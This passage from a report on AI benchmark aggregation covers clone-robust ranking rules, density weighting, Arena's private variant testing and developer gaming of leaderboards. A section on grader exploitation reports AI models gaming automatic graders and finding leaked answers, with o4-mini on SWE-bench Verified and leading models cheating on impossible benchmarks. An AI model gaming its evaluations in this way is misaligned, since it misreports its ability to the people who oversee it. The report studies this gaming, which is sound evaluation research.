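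A copy of a test repeats an existing condition, so it can't change the ratings. This also fixes the gap in Nash averaging. In the example with models E and F, the deviation ratings are −50 and −28, with or without the extra test. E's rating is harsh, though, because it depends entirely on E's worse test.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. Two players picked models and a third picked a task. Each model player's payoff was its model's lead over the other model on that task, and the task player's payoff was the size of the gap. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first, each with different strengths. Claude was good at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. A tie is a reasonable way to describe such models, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one of them.

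The ranking also depends on how the payoffs are defined. In this three-player game, A rates higher than B, at −4.4 to −6.7. The task player earns 30 points when maths separates the models but only 20 when code or law does, which favours the model that is good at maths. Nash averaging had them tied, and the plain average had B ahead. These rankings all come from the same six scores, with no copied tests, so immunity to clones isn't enough to decide which rule to use.

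These methods are also hard to run on user-submitted prompts, because they need a result for every pair of models on every prompt, and public leaderboards usually have only one comparison per prompt. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that scaling beyond that would be difficult.

### When the clones are imperfect

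Two versions of a model rarely finish next to each other on every test. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones in two ways:

- α is the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other.
- β is the average number of other candidates ranked between them.

Both α and β are zero for perfect clones, but they can differ a lot otherwise. If one voter in ten ranks 98 candidates between two that every other voter ranks next to each other, α is 0.1 and β is 9.8.

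Even a tiny α is enough to break Tideman's guarantee. Suppose 21 tests rank three models, X, Y and Z.

| Number of tests | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | X, Y, Z |
| 10 | Z, Y, X |
| 1 | X, Z, Y |

X beats each of the others 11 to 10, so ranked pairs and Schulze elect it. All but one of the tests put X and Y next to each other. If X and Y counted as clones, Y should win once X withdraws, but Z beats Y 11 to 10. Adding equal numbers of tests to the first two rows can make α arbitrarily small without removing the problem. Delemazure proves that every rule that follows the majority between two candidates fails in this way.

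A weaker guarantee requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can withdraw without changing whether the winner comes from the pair. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all fail even this, however small α is. With three candidates and no ties for first place, instant runoff satisfies it if α is at most a third, and the other two always do. Most leaderboards have far more than three models, so the three-candidate results don't help much.

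Near-clones seem to cause fewer problems in real elections than the theory suggests. Delemazure examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure skating competitions and 2,581 small panels that ranked statements on political topics. None of the Scottish elections had perfect clones, but many had near-clones, almost always from the same party. The table gives the share of near-clone pairs (α above 0 and at most 0.2) for which removing either candidate left the result intact.

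| Voting rule | Scottish elections | Discussion panels | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Borda count | 84% | 71% | 100% |
| Most first choices | 84% | 73% | 100% |

The rules that resist perfect clones also did better with near-clones, except in figure skating, where the winner was usually clear under any rule. But these rules still failed for about one pair in six on the discussion panels. Those panels had only five voters each, which is closer to the nine components of the Artificial Analysis index than to a Scottish election with hundreds of ballots. With nine components, a single test that separates two similar models makes α at least 0.11.

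Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can do better with four or more candidates. One suggestion is to choose the winner by lottery and require only that removing a near-clone changes each candidate's chances by a limited amount, which would depend on α or β. Maximal lotteries are an obvious rule to test this way, but the study didn't include them.

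## What reweighting did to rankings on real benchmark scores

Proofs and small examples show how clone-robust rules behave when every model has a score on every benchmark. In published results, many scores are missing, and most benchmarks resemble a few others without being copies of them. Lin and Lin tested several rules under these conditions, mostly by adding copies of existing benchmarks and counting how many places each model moved in the ranking.

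### Copies added to developers' scores

The main collection has 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark have a score, so a typical configuration has about 15. Duplicate benchmarks therefore affect an average more than the total of 148 suggests. Adding four copies of one benchmark to an equally weighted average of 15 scores raises that benchmark's share from 1/15 (7%) to 5/19 (26%).

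Lin and Lin picked eight benchmarks that many models had taken, added four copies of each in turn, and recalculated the ranking. Each copy had the same model scores as the original.

| Rule | Average move (places) | Largest move | Average move, paraphrased descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of standard scores | 5.91 | 127 | 5.91 |
| Response curves, equal weights | 1.95 | 73 | 1.95 |
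| Response curves, density weights | 0.63 | 44 | 0.96 |

Density weighting, which gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, cut the average move by 68% compared with equal weights. Paraphrasing affects only this rule, because the other two ignore descriptions. Switching from a plain average to response curves had a larger effect than density weighting, probably because the curves give little weight to scores near 0% or 100%.

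Density weighting also helped when a straight-line fit replaced the S-shaped curves. On the 127 configurations that had enough scores, it reduced the average change in rank from 1.04 places to 0.22.

### When few models have taken the copies

A new version of a test rarely has results for every model tested on the original, so Lin and Lin repeated the experiment with scores on the copies for only some of those models. The table shows the average number of places a model moved in the ranking. The last column gives results for the neighbourhood-graph rule of Berriaud and colleagues.

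| Models with the original score that also have the copies | Equal weights | Density, one weight per benchmark | Density, weights per model | Neighbourhood graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

At 25%, density weighting with one weight per benchmark did worse than equal weighting. It moved models further in 11 of the 24 trials at that level. The straight-line fit showed the same reversal, with models moving 0.57 places under density weighting and 0.55 under equal weighting.

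This happens because missing scores distort weights split among copies. Suppose models G and H both score 90 in maths and 60 in code and law, and model B still scores 60, 70 and 70. Somebody lists four copies of the maths test. H takes all four, while G and B take none.

| Rule | G | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copies | 70 | 70 | 66.7 |
| Equal weights | 70 | 81.4 | 66.7 |
| Density, one weight per benchmark | 62.7 | 70 | 69.1 |
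| Density, weights per model | 70 | 70 | 66.7 |

Equal weights distort only H's score, because only H has extra maths results. Density weighting gives each of the five maths entries a weight of 1/5. For H these add up to 1, as intended, but G and B have one maths score each, so maths counts for a fifth of what it should in their totals. B overtakes G even though neither has a score on any of the copies. In general, if there are k copies and a model has scores on the original and r of the copies, the group's weight for that model is (1 + r)/(k + 1) instead of 1. When three quarters of the models lack the copies, density weighting distorts the scores of those models, while equal weighting distorts only the scores of the remaining quarter.

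Fixed weights can solve this only by ignoring the copy. If the original has weight a and the copy has weight b, maths has weight a for a model scored only on the original and a + b for a model scored on both. The two are equal only if b is zero.

Calculating the weights separately for each model restores G's maths score to full weight. This per-model rule moved models less than equal weighting did in all 88 trials, and by only 0.15 places on average at 25%. Lin and Lin developed the rule after seeing the reversal and tested it on the same collection, so a new one would be a stronger test. The neighbourhood graph did best with complete copies, but it too assigns one weight per benchmark, and it lost most of its advantage as scores went missing.

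The 25% case is common. Lin and Lin paired each of the 148 benchmarks with the one whose description was most similar. For 66 of them, at most a quarter of the models scored on the benchmark were also scored on its match. Density weighting mainly harmed the rankings of models with few results. In the 25% trials, models with three to nine scores moved 0.18 places further under density weighting than under equal weighting, while models with at least 30 moved 0.10 places less.

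Fixed density weights also give developers a new way to lower a rival's score. B's developer could propose four copies of the maths test and get results from other models listed. If G's developer didn't run the copies, G would lose most of the weight on its best subject. Per-model weights prevent this, because a test can't affect the weights of a model that hasn't taken it.

### Independent measurements of the same benchmarks

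Artificial Analysis had run thirteen of the 148 benchmarks itself, which gave Lin and Lin a naturally occurring case of repetition. They added its scores for models whose developers had already reported a result. Under equal weighting, this raised the thirteen benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1%. Under the per-model rule, the share rose only from 33.7% to 35.9% when both sources used the same description of each benchmark. It reached 39.4% when the descriptions were written separately, so the rule missed some of the repetition just because the wording differed.

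Models moved by an average of 5.61 places under equal weights, and by 4.20 or 4.95 under the per-model rule. These moves are harder to interpret than those in the copying trials, because the new scores add information and should change the ranking somewhat.

The per-model rule doesn't keep the thirteen benchmarks' share of the composite from rising when most of the added results are first measurements. When Lin and Lin also added Artificial Analysis's scores for models whose developers had reported nothing on those benchmarks, the share rose to about 57% under the per-model rule and 60% under equal weights. A model's only score on a benchmark isn't a repeat, so the rule doesn't discount it. A designer who doesn't want these benchmarks to make up more than half of the composite would have to set explicit weights.

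### BIG-bench and Artificial Analysis

Lin and Lin also ran copying trials on two fuller tables. One is a version of BIG-bench, an older collection of language tasks, with results for 30 configurations of early language models on 143 tasks and 99.6% of the cells filled. Before running these trials, they set a rule for when one weight per benchmark should be safe. The rule requires that benchmarks with very similar descriptions have at least half their models in common, and that nearly all models have results on enough distinct benchmarks.

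The rule accepted 192 of 336 trials. Density weighting reduced the average move in these trials from 0.22 places to 0.06, but increased the move in 15. The developers' scores from the main experiment fail both conditions.

The Artificial Analysis table, from September 2026, has 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks, with 64% of the cells filled. Adding four copies of one benchmark moved the most affected model by an average of 98.9 places under equal weights and 15.9 under density weights. A move of 15.9 places can reflect a small change in score, because the median gap between neighbouring models was 0.0042 standard deviations. At that spacing, a shift of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can carry a model past twenty others. How well density weighting limited the moves also depended on the embedding model used to compare the descriptions. With the smallest of three embedding models,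 the furthest move was 24.1 places.

### No clear gain in prediction

If repeated tests distort estimates of ability, correcting their weights might also improve predictions for benchmarks outside the collection. Lin and Lin checked this by comparing the two weightings in the prediction test mentioned earlier. The table gives the average rank correlation with the held-out benchmarks.

| Held-out benchmarks | Equal weights | Density weights | Difference (95% interval) |
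|---|---|---|---|
| 120 from developers' scores | 0.799 | 0.802 | +0.002 (−0.002 to 0.007) |
| 50 from developers' scores, using models with more results | 0.840 | 0.839 | −0.002 (−0.010 to 0.008) |
| 131 BIG-bench tasks | 0.245 | 0.249 | +0.004 (−0.001 to 0.008) |

None of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. On the Artificial Analysis data, using density weights to predict where a model would do better or worse than its general level raised the correlation from 0.473 to 0.483, which could easily be chance.

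Adding more benchmarks helped much more than reweighting them. When Lin and Lin replaced a suite of ten benchmarks with the full collection, the correlations under density weighting rose by 0.036 and 0.035 in the two tests on developers' scores. On BIG-bench, going from ten tasks to the full set added 0.083. The gains were about as large under equal weights. Developers used different settings for some benchmarks, which weakens the evidence from their scores. Without the 38 benchmarks that had unresolved differences, the gain was 0.024 and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

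Missing scores lowered the correlation by more than any weighting rule raised it. When Lin and Lin gave the BIG-bench table the same pattern of gaps as the developers' scores, the correlation fell from 0.230 to 0.084 under density weights and 0.085 under equal weights. The correlation also depended on which scores were missing. It was 0.174 when a random quarter of the BIG-bench scores were kept, 0.112 when high scores were much more likely to be kept than low ones, and 0.074 with the opposite bias.

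### What stability is worth without better prediction

The null result is less surprising given that density and equal weights produce very similar rankings. Two such rankings can't differ much in how well they predict a third. For example, density weighting cut the combined weight of the six versions of RULER, a long-input test, by more than half, yet the two rankings of the 32 configurations with any RULER score correlated at 0.997.

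Correlation is also a poor measure of the changes people care about. If all 354 configurations moved by two places, the old and new rankings would still have a rank correlation of 0.9998, but a developer would notice their model dropping from first to third. Removing MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard changed the leader, yet Sha and Zhao found that nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten and that Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.946.

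Stability has some value even if predictions don't improve, because it reduces the gain from adding copies. But it can't be the only goal, since an alphabetical list of models would pass every copying test. A rule should add stability without making predictions worse, and the evidence that the per-model rule does so is fairly good. In the test with 50 held-out benchmarks, its correlation differed from that of equal weighting by −0.0008, with an interval from −0.0045 to 0.0029. Even the low end of that interval is a smaller loss than 0.01, which Lin and Lin had set as the largest acceptable.

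The copying trials measure how far added copies move the ranking from its original order, which may already favour one subject. The prediction test can't show whether it does, because the held-out benchmarks come from the same collection. If the collection has too many maths benchmarks, the held-out set will too, although counting each family equally reduces the problem. A hospital or a law firm can't use either test to find out whether the mix of subjects suits its work.

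Weighting can improve predictions when the target is specific. Lin and Lin estimated 21 configurations' accuracy on HMMT, a maths contest, from one attempt at each HMMT question and scores on four other benchmarks. With five equal weights, the mean squared error was 78.2. Giving more weight to HMMT and the two other maths contests reduced it to 32.9. About 60% of that improvement came with raising HMMT's own weight from 20% to 47%. The extra gain from favouring the other maths contests was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Discounting maths tests because they resemble each other would have been a mistake when predicting HMMT accuracy.

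### Repeated questions in MMLU

Kaisers and colleagues looked for repetition inside a single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used results from HELM, a public evaluation project, for 76 models on 14,042 questions. They found 106 questions that appear twice, 78 of them in both clinical knowledge and college medicine. The other 28 repeat within a subject, including 11 in college physics and 11 in high school psychology.

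To find near-duplicates, they measured the angle between each question's embedding and its closest neighbour's. They fitted a straight line to the middle 90% of the sorted angles and set the cut-off where the smallest angles fell far below the line. This cut-off was 27.4°, and 740 questions had angles below it, including the 212 exact duplicates.

The examples suggest that 740 overstates the number of real repeats. Two questions 1.1° apart differ only by a stray space. But another pair, 11.2° apart, asks which of four countries emitted the most carbon dioxide in 2017, once in total and once per person. Two questions 22.7° apart, one about a price ceiling and the other about a price floor, have opposite answers. Two others, 24.8° apart, share a long passage from a Chinese emperor's letter to George III but ask about different parts of it. Kaisers and colleagues count such pairs as redundant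 because they share so much text, but a model could easily get one question right and the other wrong, as with the look-alike questions in RedundantQA.

The Spectral Average, which gives less weight to questions in crowded areas, changed the ranking only slightly. Of the 2,850 pairs of models, 21 swapped places compared with the plain average, and the top ten stayed in the same order. This is about what one would expect from so few duplicates, since the 106 extra questions make up 0.75% of the exam. A model that scored 10 points higher on them than on the rest would gain less than 0.1 points from the repetition. The Spectral Average also reweights every other question, so the 21 swaps aren't all due to duplicates.

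Averaging by subject changed the rankings more. It swapped 55 pairs of models compared with the plain average, and all but two of the leading models changed rank. The largest subject, with 1,534 questions, makes up 10.9% of the plain average but only 1/57, or 1.8%, of the subject average. For MMLU, how much each subject counts therefore matters more than removing repeated questions. Kaisers and colleagues argue that their rating favours models with broader abilities, but they don't test whether it predicts performance elsewhere better than the other averages.

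### Correlated metrics in other rankings

Designers also face this problem when they combine several measures of the same output. *PhysicsBench* (2026) ranks 66 models that generate engineering designs or predict physical quantities such as air pressure on a car. Many of its metrics overlap, such as the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error of the same predictions. Each metric gets a weight in proportion to

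1 / (1 + sum of its absolute rank correlations with the other metrics)

which is the inverse-density rule with correlation as the measure of similarity. Correlation is a more reasonable guide here than between benchmarks, because the metrics come from the same predictions. But good models do well on most metrics, which weakens the correction. Suppose five error metrics correlate perfectly with each other, three other metrics measure different things, and all remaining correlations are 0.5. Equal weights give the error metrics 62.5% of the total, and this rule reduces that only to 54%. If the remaining correlations were zero, it would be 25%.

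The choice of weights matters most for models that are nearly tied. In one comparison on car aerodynamics, the models in sixth to eighth place score 36.2, 35.9 and 35.8. *PhysicsBench* warns that reweighting can reorder models this close.

Repetition doesn't always affect the ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026) tests how well 13 models use financial software tools and averages nine metrics. Six come from a language model acting as judge, so its ratings carry two thirds of the weight. Dropping any one metric, or combining the metrics differently, left the same three models at the top and kept Kendall's τ at 0.974 or higher. With 13 models and no ties, that means at most one pair swapped places. But dropping one judged metric still leaves five, so that part of the check can't rule out a bias shared by all the judge's ratings.

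By contrast, *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* found that merging just two pairs of benchmarks reordered much of the ranking, so a designer can't assume a ranking will be stable because another leaderboard's was.

### What a developer could still try

None of these experiments involved a developer trying to win. The repeated questions in MMLU were probably accidental, and Lin and Lin inserted their copies themselves, choosing benchmarks with many results. A developer would instead choose the test on which its own model had the largest lead over its closest rivals.

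The average move across 354 configurations is also a poor measure of how much one determined developer could gain, because most models have no score on the copied benchmark and their small moves pull the average down. The largest moves, 44 places with exact copies and 55 with paraphrases under fixed density weights, are a better indication of the risk, but those models were not necessarily near the top.

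A developer could also adapt to the rule. The embedding model that Lin and Lin used is public, so a developer could write hundreds of accurate descriptions of a copied test and submit the one furthest from the original. Under per-model weights, a developer could run its model on several moderately different maths tests and report all the scores. Each test would keep much of its weight, so maths would count for more in that model's composite score but not in those of rivals that hadn't taken the tests.

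Gordienko and colleagues come closer to modelling a developer who wants to win. They use real scores to calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. Their developer is also hypothetical, and changes the model's scores rather than the list of tests. A similar calculation for added tests would find, for each model and weighting rule, the few additions that move that model up the most.

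## Gaming that deduplication does not stop

Developers rarely control a leaderboard's list of tests, but they control their own models and often decide which results the public sees. One way to write a system's score is

composite = Σ w × (t + e + b) / Σ w

where the sums cover the tests on which the system has a result. For each test, w is the weight, t is the score the system would get if the test worked as intended, e is random error and b is any inflation of the score. Deduplication and reweighting change only w. Selective reporting changes which tests the sums cover, and publishing the best of many variants makes e positive on average. Training on test material, tuning to a known format and exploiting a grader all raise b.

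### Choosing which results to report

If A's developer doesn't publish A's law result, A averages 70 on maths and code and overtakes B, whose average across all three tests stays at 66.7. Recalculating the weights for each model doesn't help, because it gives maths and code half the weight each, which produces the 70. Lin and Lin also take the reported scores as given when they set their weights. Response curves can account for the omission of a test that every model finds hard, but they can't show that A is worse at law than its other results suggest.

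Developers can also choose how to run a test. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls OpenAI's choice of setup a form of gaming, though he accepts that OpenAI could perhaps justify it. Either way, the score isn't comparable with scores from other setups. Artificial Analysis avoids both problems by running every test itself under the same conditions.

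### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a developer has two variants of a model, both with a true average of 60. On each evaluation, each variant has an equal chance of scoring 57 or 63. The higher score is 63 unless both variants score 57, which happens a quarter of the time. If the developer publishes only the higher score, the published score averages 61.5, although neither variant's true average is above 60.

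The excess grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best result will on average exceed the true average by the following multiples of the standard error.

| Equally good variants | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

Suppose A and B still have true averages of 63.3 and 66.7, and the composite has a standard error of 2 points. The best of ten variants of A scores 66.4 on average. The best of twenty scores 67.1 on average, which is higher than B's average if B's developer submits only once. Deduplication would not change these scores, because every test is distinct and every variant took the same tests.

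A composite of many tests reduces this gain if the errors are independent. Nine equally weighted tests with errors of 6 points each give a composite with an error of 2 points, so choosing the best of ten variants gains 3.1 points. But if the developer can report a different variant's result on each test, the gain is 1.54 × 6, or 9.2 points. Epoch AI's index uses each model's best result across settings, so models with results at more settings probably get a small, unintended advantage of this kind.

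### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks AI models by having users submit prompts and vote on pairs of anonymous answers. It calculates ratings from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, in which AI model i beats AI model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j), where π is an AI model's strength. Each prompt therefore acts as a small component of the rating.

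*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing anonymously before release. Meta was testing 27 such variants shortly before it released Llama 4, Google was testing ten, and academic laboratories were testing none. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

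To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. (A summary in the same paper still gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants.)

They then ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

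The first result is what chance would produce. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so the ratings of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. This supports the argument that a developer can gain from luck, but it doesn't show that Arena's ratings are unusually noisy. The 38-point gap between the larger variants is harder to attribute to chance alone.

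Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to users, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, while its rivals' ratings also reflect new ones. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Retirement therefore affects which prompts count towards a model's rating, although it is not gaming by a developer.

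Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

### Arena's reply and what has changed

Arena disputed the size of the effect. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants raises a rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the intervals for the two identical models overlap. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test variants before release and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

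*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena partly measure different things. An 11-point gain for the best of 50 equal variants implies a standard error of about 5. A 50-point gain for the best of 20 implies that the variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 27, far more than luck would produce after 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying Arena's reply, objects that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

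That argument holds only if the variant that wins votes is also better for other purposes and is the one that people can use. Meta's Llama 4 entry is a counterexample. The leaderboard's operator said in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The operator then added the publicly released version separately.

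New votes also remove the gain from luck only gradually. If old and new votes count equally, an 11-point gain after 3,000 votes is still about 6.6 points after another 2,000. In 2025, LMArena, as the operator was then called, began to mark a model's rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 post-release votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer could test ten variants without triggering this rule and still get about two thirds of the gain from luck that it would get from testing 50.

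By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* had dropped the threshold. Any model that Arena tested anonymously now has a preliminary rating until it collects enough new votes after release. A developer that offers early access on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and set a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change. Developers may test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and receive the results privately. Readers can see that a rating is preliminary, but not how many variants the developer tried.

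### Training on the test and tuning to its format

Training a model on a benchmark's questions doesn't change weights based on test descriptions, because the test stays the same. Weights based on results can make the problem worse. If only a few models have trained on a test, its correlation with other tests falls, so a rule that favors independent tests gives it more weight.

Nash averaging is vulnerable in a different way. It originally scored A and B equally, at 66. If training on the maths test raises B's score there to 90, as in the earlier example, the rule moves all the weight to code and law, where B scores lowest. B then gets 70 and A gets 50, so B gains a 20-point lead from contaminating a test that ends up with no weight.

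Faulty questions increase the advantage of memorising answers. Stanford HAI (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used benchmarks, from 2% of the maths questions in MMLU to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model that has seen the key scores higher on that question than one that solves the problem correctly.

A developer can also tune a model to a type of test without seeing any of its questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game in which an evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a developer then chooses a model to maximise its score. They prove that if the published tasks leave out anything that matters to society, no fixed rule can guarantee the model that would serve society best. Suppose a composite is the average of scores in maths, code and law, and a developer has enough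 effort left to gain either 10 points in law or 20 in medicine. Working on law adds 3.3 points to the composite, while working on medicine adds nothing, however the three subjects are weighted.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this incentive. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, distinguishes an ability from the kind of task a benchmark uses to measure it, and from the particular questions on one version of the test. A developer who knows the kind of task can practise on similar tasks without needing the actual questions.

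Singh and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from such practice. They trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
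|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed prompts, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. The lower MMLU score also doesn't prove that the extra ability is useless, since MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and Arena users mostly want something else.

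Private testing adds to this advantage. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of Arena's prompts when they ran one variant and 19.4% when they ran three. Practising on old prompts helps a model with new ones, partly because many recur. Of the prompts they received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Exploiting the grader

Some models raise their own scores without help from the developer. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported on a search through CAISI's records of past agent evaluations. An AI tool flagged suspicious solutions, and people checked the flagged solutions that had succeeded.

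CAISI separates two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model finds information during the test that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic check without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kind of cheating | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security puzzles | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
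| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Exploiting known software flaws | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five cases of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were 1% of the model's 498 tasks, so the cheating raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point and did not change the scores of the other four models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes.

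Failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess answers on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI warns against reading the figures as absolute rates for any model, because the evaluations used different models and numbers of attempts.

Other evaluators have reported larger effects. CAISI's *Background* describes a Scale AI test in which blocking access to a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any pass had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These tests were designed to expose cheating, so the rates don't show how much it inflates ordinary scores.

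Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement, so a model can cheat without understanding that it is breaking a rule. A model that follows the evaluator's intent scores lower than an equally capable model that doesn't. Removing duplicate tests doesn't remove that difference, because the remaining tests still count false passes in their scores.

### Who has changed the list of tests

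There seems to be no documented case of a developer adding a duplicate test to an AI composite to raise its own model's rank. It may still have happened, since a developer who proposes a second maths benchmark can always give an innocent reason. But the publishers of most indices choose the tests themselves, so developers have had easier ways to raise their scores than adding a duplicate.

Repeated prompts are common on Arena. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from the platform and found that removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20.1%, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. Arena's users submitted the prompts, and Singh and colleagues don't suggest that developers planted them.

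There is some evidence that companies respond to the components of an index. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose sharply after its first release because companies had learned which disclosures it counted. Whether this is gaming is debatable, since publishing the information an index counts does make a company more transparent.

The documented changes to lists of tests in 2026 came from the organisations that run the indices. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests in June, removed a fourth and changed the weights. In September, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped an older science test that had become too easy, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to prevent gaming.

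Before the September update, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described GPT-6 Astra's performance on the index as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Under the new version, GPT-6 Astra led by 4 points. It was ahead on both added tests, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found it about 45 Elo points behind on GDPval-AA v2, an existing test of office work. The case shows how much a developer could gain by influencing the choice of tests, though nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis chose them to favour OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first under the new version. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model scores, warns that differences between index versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

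Sha and Zhao ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard using every possible set of four of its six benchmarks. The set that best matched the full ranking put about 3% of model pairs in a different order, and the worst put about 12% in a different order. When they kept all six benchmarks and drew 10,000 sets of random weights, 23 different models ranked first at least once.

A component's formula and name can also change together. Arena's leaderboard for agents had a score called Bash Recovery, which measured how quickly a model recovered from mistakes on the command line. A model that made no mistakes got no credit. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new formula based on failures per command and a new name, Bash Reliability. In November, Arena renamed another component and retired a third, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. A reader who sees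 only the names can't tell that Bash Reliability is a new measurement and not the old test renamed.

### Does breadth protect a composite?

With nine equally weighted tests, inflating one score by 20 points raises the composite by only 2.2 points. A composite therefore seems harder to game than a single test, but it also gives a developer nine tests in which to look for a flaw.

Suppose each flaw adds 20 points on every test it affects, and a developer has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. The table shows the developer's chance of overtaking a rival.

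| Tests and flaws | Rival leads by 5 points | Rival leads by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 10% |
| Nine tests, each with its own flaw | 5% | 61% |
| Nine tests in three groups, one flaw per group | 27% | 27% |
| Nine tests, all with the same flaw | 10% | 10% |

The average gain is 2 points in every row, but its distribution differs. When the flaws are separate, the developer needs three of them to close a 5-point gap, which is unlikely. One flaw is enough to close a 2-point gap, and the developer has nine chances to find one. Breadth therefore protects large leads better than small ones, and the leading models on an index are often only a point or two apart.

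A composite protects large leads much less when its tests share flaws. With three groups of tests that each share a flaw, exploiting a single flaw raises the composite by 6.7 points, and the composite is easier to game than one test. An auditor who compares questions or scores may not identify these groups correctly. Two tests of unrelated subjects can use the same grading software, and two maths tests with highly correlated scores can have entirely different weaknesses.

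In the current Artificial Analysis index, AI graders decide at least part of the score on AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, which together have 45% of the weight. The two terminal benchmarks, which share a grading method, have another 25%. An answering style that appeals to AI graders in general could raise scores in three of the four categories at once. One trick would not necessarily work on all of these benchmarks, because the tasks differ widely and the grading varies too. AA-Briefcase, for example, uses panels of judges from three companies.

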